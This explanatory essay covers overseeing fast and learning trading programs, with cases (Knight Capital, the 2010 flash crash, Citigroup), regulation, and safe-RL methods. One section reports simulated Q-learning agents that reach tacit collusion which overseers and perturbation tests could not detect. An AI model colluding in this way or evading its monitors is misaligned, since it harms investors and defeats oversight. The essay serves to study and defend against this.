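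Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, though the final loss depended on the prices at which it closed its positions. At that rate, a human takeover lasting 2.7 seconds would have cost about $460,000, a thousandth of the total. Human reaction time therefore explains very little of the loss. Knight's staff spent most of the time trying to understand the problem while the program kept trading at the same speed. Someone with permission to disconnect SMARS at the first sight of a strange position might have prevented most of the loss.

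A year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight responded by fixing only the system involved. One of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but SMARS had no equivalent. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case.

SMARS was conventional software with an installation error. It did not learn, so the case is not evidence of how often learning agents fail or whether they would fail in this way. It does show how much damage a fast program can do while competent people are watching it, and how an attempted repair can spread that damage. Those dangers apply to a learner too, and its faults may be harder to find than the piece of code Knight's engineers were looking for, because they may be spread over thousands of network weights.

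A learner rewarded for profit would at least have received bad rewards for such trades and might have changed its behaviour. The rewards give no such protection when the harmful behaviour is profitable.

### When the harm looks like good trading

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found behaviour of this kind in a simulated market. Two agents know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period and decide how much of it to trade. Some other traders place random orders, and a third group responds only to the price. A market maker, who buys and sells to keep trading going, sees the combined total of the agents' orders and the random orders, but not who placed them, and then sets the price.

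If both agents trade heavily on what they know, the price moves towards the asset's true value and they make less profit. They would earn more in total if both traded lightly. But each could earn more in the short run by trading heavily while the other traded lightly, so in ordinary competition neither trades lightly.

The two agents use Q-learning. Their state contains the last price, the last asset's value and the present asset's value. They have no access to each other's orders, can't exchange messages, and have no information that another agent exists. Each chooses actions at random at first, then increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimated value. The researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times for each type of market and continued each run until both strategies had stayed the same for a million periods.

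In a market with few random orders and many investors who responded only to the price, the two agents earned about 10% more than they would have in competition. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, in which they act as a single monopolist, they averaged about 0.75.

The two agents had learned to use the price as a signal. Both traded lightly after a period in which the price had moved only moderately with the asset's value. After a strong movement, which usually meant that someone had traded heavily, both traded heavily for a period or two and lost profit. The researchers tested this by adding unexpected random orders. Disturbances of 0.25% of an agent's usual order had no effect on average, but disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a similar burst of heavy trading. When the researchers removed the last price from what the agents could observe, the extra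 profit disappeared.

In markets with many random orders, prices reveal too little for this to work, yet the agents still earned more than in competition. The reason lies in how their estimates change. In the main experiments, each new result counts for 1% of an estimate and the old value for 99%. Leave future profits aside, and suppose an agent values heavy trading at 3 and light trading at 2. By bad luck, the random orders go the same way as its own, the price moves against it and it loses 150. The estimate for heavy trading falls to

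$$0.99 \times 3 - 0.01 \times 150 = 1.47$$

and the agent switches to light trading. It now has little reason to try heavy trading again, so the low estimate stays. If it had gained 150 instead, the estimate would have risen to 4.47, but the agent would have kept trading heavily and the estimate would have come back down. Bad luck therefore leaves a lasting mark on heavy trading and good luck does not. Both agents end up too cautious, and because both are cautious, both profit. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

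Either way, prices reflect less of what the informed traders know, and other investors find it harder to trade without moving the price.

An overseer would have no reason to block the agents' orders. Each order is smaller than a competitive trader's would be, and most risk managers ask for cautious trading. The overseer at each firm would see an agent that earned steady profits and sent no suspicious messages. Nobody could call those profits excessive without knowing what the agents would have earned in competition. Dou and colleagues could calculate this for their simulated market, but nobody can for a real one. Disturbing the price to see how the agents respond would reveal the first kind of behaviour but not the second, because the over-cautious agents did not react at all.

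Whether this counts as collusion is disputed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, which the researchers themselves say is absent. They also accept that the over-cautious behaviour may not count as collusion under a stricter definition. The objection has some force in court, where agreement and intent matter, but the simulated investors' losses are the same either way.

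A more serious doubt is that real agents might not get this far. The experiments needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods, in a market whose rules never changed. At one decision a second, 20 million periods would take more than two and a half years of trading days. At a thousand decisions a second, the shortest runs would take less than one trading day, but the longest would still take about six and a half years. The main experiments also had only two informed traders, and the effect weakens with more of them. The evidence so far comes from simulation. It shows that learners can reach such an outcome without anyone intending it, but not that they have done so in a real market.

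### Where people still have time

Many trading decisions allow much more time than a race does. If the pension fund sells its 100,000 shares in ten pieces over a London trading day, its staff have about 50 minutes to consider each piece. An investor who reviews a portfolio once a week has days. An overseer could use HIRL's form of approval for such decisions and lose only working time.

Having a person approve large trading decisions protects against a bad decision, but not against a fault in the fast program that usually carries it out. At Knight, one person working at the Pong overseer's pace could have read the 212 customer orders in under four minutes. All the harm arose in the next step, when the SMARS program turned them into millions of orders.

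Slow decisions can also be too numerous for a person to supervise. The 2023 proposal replaced the fixed wait for Nasdaq's patient orders with one set by a reinforcement learner. Every 30 seconds, the program uses 142 kinds of data about a share to either keep the wait as it is or change it by a quarter or half of a millisecond. A person could comfortably judge one such decision in 30 seconds, but Nasdaq listed 6,257 shares in this part of its market, so the program would make about 200 decisions a second.

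### Learning live or trading live

A firm can use reinforcement learning in a live market without letting the agent learn there. It trains the agent on past or simulated data, freezes the policy and then deploys it. The agent may still respond to every new price, but it no longer explores or changes its policy, so the overseer doesn't have to deal with the mistakes an agent makes early in training.

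Nasdaq's system is the best-documented example, although it belongs to an exchange and does not itself trade. Its developers trained it on an order book simulated from early 2022 data for 380 stocks. They planned to retrain it every week outside market hours and to install the new version only if it performed better than the old one. This gives engineers time to test each version before it affects an investor. The SEC approved the proposal in September 2023. The developers had also considered a version that would respond to every order, but judged the training too difficult and the system too slow for an exchange that works in billionths of a second.

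Trading firms disclose less. Hudson River Trading describes its agent learning only in a simulator and does not report that it ever traded real money. JPMorgan's LOXM, which the Financial Times described in 2017, learned from billions of real and simulated past trades how to carry out share orders. This again suggests that the agent was trained away from the market and then used live.

The Canadian bank RBC comes closest to claiming that an agent learns live. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, a trade press article, reports that the bank's system, Aiden, carries out clients' share orders and that the bank planned to extend it to currencies and interest rates. *About Aiden*, from the bank's research institute, RBC Borealis, says that Aiden learns from its experience in the market and adjusts to changing conditions in real time. The launch announcement, carried by Markets Media, says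 that Aiden learns from each of its previous actions without continuous re-coding. The announcement of a later version, *RBC Capital Markets unveils algo for AI-based e-trading platform* in Finextra, adds that Aiden works within guardrails.

These statements could describe either of two systems. Aiden's policy may change during the trading day, in which case its overseers are watching a program that may behave differently in the afternoon than it did in the morning. Or the policy may stay fixed while reacting to new data, and engineers later use the recorded trades to train the next version. Marketers could describe either system as learning in real time, and it is unclear from RBC's wording which one clients are using.

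Freezing the policy removes the cost of live exploration, but other dangers remain. Knight's losses came from a program that did not learn. In the experiments by Dou and colleagues, the agents kept trading cautiously and profitably after their strategies had stopped changing, so freezing them at that point would have preserved the behaviour. However, those agents had adapted to each other while learning in the same market. Agents trained in separate simulators at competing firms could not do this until they, or their successors, began to learn from real trades.

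## What can protect a system that acts faster than people?

If an overseer cannot judge each order in the time the market allows, they must set limits in advance on how large an order may be, how far its price may stray and how much the firm may own. A program then applies a pre-trade control, an automatic check of each order against those limits before it reaches the market.

HIRL's Blocker also works without a person, but it estimates from examples whether an action is catastrophic. A pre-trade control instead applies a fixed rule, such as "no order above 20,000 shares". Anyone can read the rule and predict what it will stop, but it can stop only the problems its designers foresaw.

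### One order on its way to the market

For example, the agent selling 100,000 shares for a pension fund at about £10 each proposes to sell the first 10,000 at £9.98. The limits in the table are invented, but the types of check are common.

| Check | Limit | This order |
|---|---|---|
| Price | At least £9.80, or 2% below the last price | £9.98 |
| Size | 20,000 shares | 10,000 shares |
| Value | £250,000 | £99,800 |
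| Total sold for this client | 100,000 shares | 10,000 shares |
| Messages to the exchange | 100 a second | 1 |

The order passes and goes to the exchange. If the agent tried to sell all 100,000 shares at once, the size and value checks would block it. If a fault made the agent repeat the sale of 10,000 shares endlessly, every order would pass those two checks, and only the check on the running total would stop the agent, at the eleventh order. Knight Capital's faulty server was stuck in this kind of loop. To catch such loops, ESMA, the European Union's market regulator, asks firms in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) to check both the whole order and the sum of its pieces.

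A limit on exposure, meaning how much the firm owns or owes, also removes human reaction time from part of the problem. If a firm may hold at most $Q$ shares and the price falls by $\Delta$ before it can sell them, the holding costs it

$$Q\,\Delta$$

A trading firm's program can refuse any order that would exceed a set limit, without waiting for a person to take over. The firm has to count orders it has sent but not yet filled as completed. If the limit is 100,000 shares and the firm holds 90,000 with another 8,000 on order, the program must refuse a new order for 5,000, because the total could reach 103,000.

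However, a program can lose money without building up a position. If it keeps buying 1,000 shares at £10.01 and selling them at £9.99, it loses £20 each round and its position returns to zero. The message limit in the table allows 50 such rounds a second, which caps the loss at £1,000 a second, but the losses continue until something stops the program.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a system to count its repeated automatic executions and switch itself off after a set number. A designated member of staff must switch it back on, so it stays off if nobody is paying attention. This partly restores HIRL's arrangement, with one human approval for a whole batch of actions.

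### Alerts and the kill switch

The same regulation requires firms to watch their trading in real time and to generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Both the trader in charge of the program and a risk function that does not report to that trader must watch the trading.

Five seconds is quick for a person but very slow for the program, since about 63,000 average London races could run one after another in that time. In the buying and selling example, the loss reaches £5,000 by the time the alert must appear, and £35,000 if the staff need another 30 seconds to respond. The message limit keeps these losses affordable, and without it the program could lose far more in the same five seconds.

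The staff can then use the kill switch, which under the EU regulation must be able to cancel any or all of the firm's uncompleted orders immediately. It cannot cancel completed trades. For example, a firm might buy £50 million of shares and then plan to sell futures, contracts that would protect it if the market fell. If someone presses the kill switch between the two steps, the firm holds the shares without protection, and a 4% fall costs it £2 million. The regulation therefore also requires firms to plan how they will manage their remaining positions, and to be able to shut down without causing disorder in the market.

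The checks for market manipulation are much slower. A firm's surveillance system may deliver its alerts at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of the next trading day if part of the work is manual. A learner that discovered a profitable form of manipulation in the morning could practise it until the market closed.

The main American rule, which already applied to Knight in 2012, is less specific. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have unreasonable prices or sizes, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, and its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The rule does not specify how many seconds an alert may take or explicitly require a kill switch. Brokers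 test their controls periodically, and the chief executive bases a yearly certification on these tests, according to *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator.

### Five seconds in May 2010

As a last defence, the exchange can pause trading for everyone. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an event known as the flash crash. The staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

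At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an index of large US companies, worth about $4.1 billion. To keep it from overwhelming the market, its designers had limited its selling rate to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. This would have worked on an ordinary day, but the program took no account of price or time. As prices fell, fast traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Because the limit rose with trading volume, the program sold faster during the crisis. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same firm had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

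The futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, a Chicago Mercantile Exchange mechanism that detects an impending cascade of price falls automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise, although the program kept selling for several more minutes.

The report credits the pause with easing the pressure to sell and letting buyers return. That is plausible, but nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause to check. The timing shows that a pause can be useful even if no person decides anything during it. Staff alerted after five seconds, as EU law now allows, would have learned of the trouble when the pause was over.

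Shares fared worse than futures. Many trading firms had their own automatic stops, which suspended their programs when prices moved too far. Each stop protected the firm that used it, but as firms stopped one by one, the remaining sellers found fewer and fewer buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier value, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which they rarely do. A pause for the whole market doesn't leave sellers without buyers in this way, because it stops both together.

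US exchanges have since introduced pauses for single shares. If a price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Frequent pauses can also cause trouble. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015. The pauses made it hard for traders to work out what a fund was worth when they could not trade the shares it held.

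### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the value into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended value. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traces the order through the bank's defences.

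| Stage | Stopped | Still live |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks where the trader entered the order | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| First checks in the trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions while the orders were trading | $163 billion | About $26 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader after 14 minutes | The rest, except $1.4 billion already sold | None |

A hard block is a limit that a trader cannot override, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. One window listed 711 messages of both kinds, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft ones together. Another window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

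European share prices fell briefly but sharply, and one broad index dropped just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates British banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

This desk lacked the most important limit, one on the value of the whole basket, though the corresponding desk in New York had had one since 2013. There was a limit of $2 billion on each share, but the basket contained 349 different shares, so the average order was worth about $1.3 billion and passed despite the absurd total.

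Another limit was out of date. At the start of the pandemic, when markets became volatile, Citigroup had raised the level at which its trading system suspended orders, and it had not since checked whether the new level was effective.

The people who were supposed to notice the problem did little. It was a public holiday in Britain, and the usual monitoring team had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error. That desk did not pass on any of 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of them, and the team did not send an e-mail until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

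Still, a person was able to stop the sale because the selling program spread the orders over the rest of the day. In 14 minutes, it sold less than 1% of what it had received. If it had sold as fast as it could, the trader would have had much less left to cancel. Unlike a limit on size, pacing gives a person time to notice a mistake that has passed every check.

ESMA's briefing of February 2026 addresses several of these weaknesses. Hard blocks are compulsory, and traders must not be able to avoid them by splitting a blocked order. Soft blocks are strongly recommended, and dismissing one should take some effort, such as re-entering the order. If Citigroup had required this, the trader would have had to retype the figure and would have had a fair chance of noticing which field it belonged in.

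### When the program keeps learning

ESMA's briefing is not binding, but it specifically mentions reinforcement learning. Some firms use it to generate trading signals, which conventional programs then turn into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA expects these firms to consider the full range of signals the system might produce when they set their limits. An engineer can often work out that range from the code of a handwritten rule, but for a neural network the firm may have to assume the worst signal the conventional program would accept.

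The EU regulation never mentions AI, but its requirements are hard to reconcile with an agent that learns during the trading day. A designated person must authorise each new program and each substantial update, and the firm must test each one outside the live market. The firm must also record who made and who approved each material change to the software. ESMA says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change.

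An agent that updates itself after every trade makes such a series of small changes. No single update seems to need approval, but by the afternoon the firm may be running a different strategy from the one it authorised in the morning. ESMA does not specify how much drift is too much. A firm could run the same 10,000 recorded situations through the approved and current versions every few minutes, and stop the learning when their decisions differ too often. The simpler way to comply is to freeze the policy during the day, as Nasdaq planned to do.

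A firm also cannot avoid the rules by having a person approve each order, because ESMA still regards an order as algorithmic trading if a program set its price, size or timing.

The UK kept a version of the same regulation after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade controls, but some tested their programs against too narrow a range of market conditions, and some compliance staff understood the programs too poorly to challenge them. The review does not mention AI, so a firm with a learning agent must work out how the general rules apply.

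The Bank of England is more concerned about many agents acting at once. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank said in April 2026 that its simulations would focus on herding, in which agents make the same trades at the same time. A single firm's limits do not protect against this. If 20 firms may each sell £50 million, together they can sell £1 billion into a falling market without any firm exceeding its limit.

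By June, the Bank of England was considering kill switches for AI trading agents, according to *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards. Computer Weekly reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, spoke of guardrails that could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. But in February, experts advising the Bank had worried that AI might shorten decision times so much that kill switches and trading pauses would struggle to keep up, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Some also worried that a kill switch could accidentally disrupt critical functions.

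### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

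These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Neither date affects trading firms for now, because ESMA confirms that algorithmic trading is not on the high-risk list, although the list is reviewed every year. If trading were added, the words "safe state" would cause the most difficulty, because a firm that stops trading with a large position open isn't safe. Article 14 also sets no reaction time, so a system could have a clearly marked stop button and trained staff and still do damage before anyone pressed the button.

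### A shield computed in advance

Researchers have developed counterparts to these defences for learning agents. The closest to a hard block is a *shield*, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The designer writes a safety rule in formal logic and builds a simplified model of the environment. A program then works out which actions could lead to a violation, immediately or several steps later, and removes them from the agent's choices.

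The calculation works backwards, like the one for catastrophes that become unavoidable long before they happen, but it also allows for bad luck. Starting from the set $U_0$ of states that break the rule, it repeatedly adds every state in which the agent has no safe action left:

$$U_{k+1} = U_k \cup \{\,s : \text{after every action in } s\text{, some event can lead into } U_k\,\}$$

When the set stops growing, the shield forbids any action that could lead into it.

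A small version of the paper's water-tank example shows why looking one step ahead is not enough. A tank holds 10 litres, and its level must never fall below 1 litre. An open valve adds one or two litres a second, while users draw off at most one. After opening or closing the valve, the agent must leave it that way for three seconds. The table shows the highest level the water could reach if the agent opens the valve and nobody uses any water.

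| Level at opening | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 litres | 6 | 8 | 10 | Allows it |
| 5 litres | 7 | 9 | 11 | Forbids it |
| 8 litres | 10 | 12 | 14 | Forbids it |

A check that covered only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 8 litres, and the tank could overflow a second later. For the same reason, the shield lets the agent close the valve only at 4 litres or more, since users might draw off 3 litres before it can open again. Between these limits, the agent is free to experiment.

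The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it, as HIRL's overseer does. In both cases the slow calculation is done beforehand, and during operation the shield only looks up the answer. The shield does not depend on what the agent has learned, so it still works when the agent forgets. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on tasks including a simulated car and Pac-Man. The shielded agents obeyed their rules throughout training and learned faster in some tasks.

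This guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at 4 litres can raise the level to 13. The calculation also becomes unmanageable as the number of states grows. A firm that trades shares in 500 companies and can hold any of 100 amounts of each has $100^{500}$ possible positions, so its designers have to simplify.

In a market, a shield can enforce limits on what the firm controls, such as the number of shares it holds, but not guarantee a maximum loss, because no model reliably predicts how far a price can fall in the next second.

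### Stopping where an expert would not go

Writing a formal rule is hard when nobody can list the dangers. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, derive the limits from the states an expert visits while doing the task, without needing to know the expert's actions. If the learning agent leaves this set of states, an emergency stop ends the run and the agent starts again.

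A small amount of performance may be lost. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, a run lasts $H$ steps, and the expert would itself leave the permitted set in a fraction $p$ of runs. Each such run can lose at most $H$, so the best policy under the stops earns, on average, no less than the expert's score minus

$$p\,H$$

If runs last 100 steps and the expert strays in 1% of them, the agent loses at most one point. In return, it doesn't waste time on states that don't help with the task. The experiments covered small grid worlds and continuous control, and in some of them agents with emergency stops learned about ten times as fast.

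These results are about the speed of learning. The stop does not prevent harm by itself, because it acts only after the agent has left the permitted states, which is too late if the first step outside them causes an accident. It also requires someone to return the agent to its starting point, which nobody can do in a live market.

The expert's record may also lack the situations in which stopping is most dangerous. If a trader's records come from calm months, the first seconds of a market panic will already fall outside the permitted set. The agent would then stop when its position most needed attention, as many firms' programs did in 2010.

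### Exploring only where the agent can return

Another approach lets the agent try new things as long as it can get back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, restrict the agent to policies that keep the probability of being able to return to its starting state above a chosen level:

$$P(\text{return}) \ge \delta$$

The researchers tested this restriction on simulated Martian terrain, where a rover may drive down a slope that it cannot climb again. Most exploration methods favour places the agent has rarely seen, which would send the rover into a crater. The restricted rover explores only where it expects to find a way out. Finding the best policy under this restriction is computationally intractable in general, so they used an approximation that is safe under the agent's beliefs but may explore less than it could.

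The chosen probability of return has to be very high, because exploration consists of many excursions. If the rover has a 99% chance of returning from each one, and the risks are independent, its chance of surviving 100 excursions is only 37%. The rover also has to judge whether it can return from places it has never visited, where its beliefs are least reliable.

A trading agent can't take back a trade, but its designers can limit the cost of an experiment by capping the size of each sale. In the pension fund example, selling the usual 10,000 shares lowers the price enough to cost the fund £100, and selling 12,000 costs £144. If the agent is never allowed to sell more than 12,000 at once, the price effect of an oversized sale costs at most £44 more than usual. The agent will then never learn what happens when it sells 30,000, but designers have to accept this if they want to know in advance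 how much its learning will cost.

### Practising elsewhere, then starting small

The agent can also do all its exploring away from the market, in a simulator or on recorded data. EU law requires firms to do much of their testing in a separate environment. The FCA found that some firms replay past periods of market stress, some invent scenarios, and some do both.

Neither shows reliably how other traders would respond to orders that nobody has placed, and with recorded data this problem grows with every decision. Suppose a new policy agrees with the recorded trader on 90% of decisions. Over a sale with 50 decisions, the chance that they agree all the way through is

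$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

Only about 50 of 10,000 recorded sales then show what the new policy would have led to from start to finish. For the others, the developers have to rely on a model again, or keep the agent's behavior so close to the recorded trader's that it can hardly improve.

Firms release a new trading program in small steps. The EU regulation requires them to set limits before deployment on the number of securities and markets traded, the size of positions, and the price, value and number of orders. The FCA describes firms that first send small pilot trades and examine them closely. People have time to judge these trades, so the firm briefly regains something like the supervision that is impossible at full speed.

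A pilot without faults is weak evidence that the program has no rare ones. After 300 orders without a fault, the fault rate could still be as high as 1% by the $3/n$ bound, and a program that sends a million orders a day could then send up to 10,000 faulty ones daily. Small trades also barely move the price, and this was the effect that the simulator was least able to reproduce. In the pension fund example, the cost of pushing down the price grows with the square of the order size, so a pilot sale of 100 shares costs the fund one penny, while a sale of 10,000 costs £100. The pilot can confirm that the program sends its orders correctly, but the firm can learn how the market responds to large orders only by sending them.
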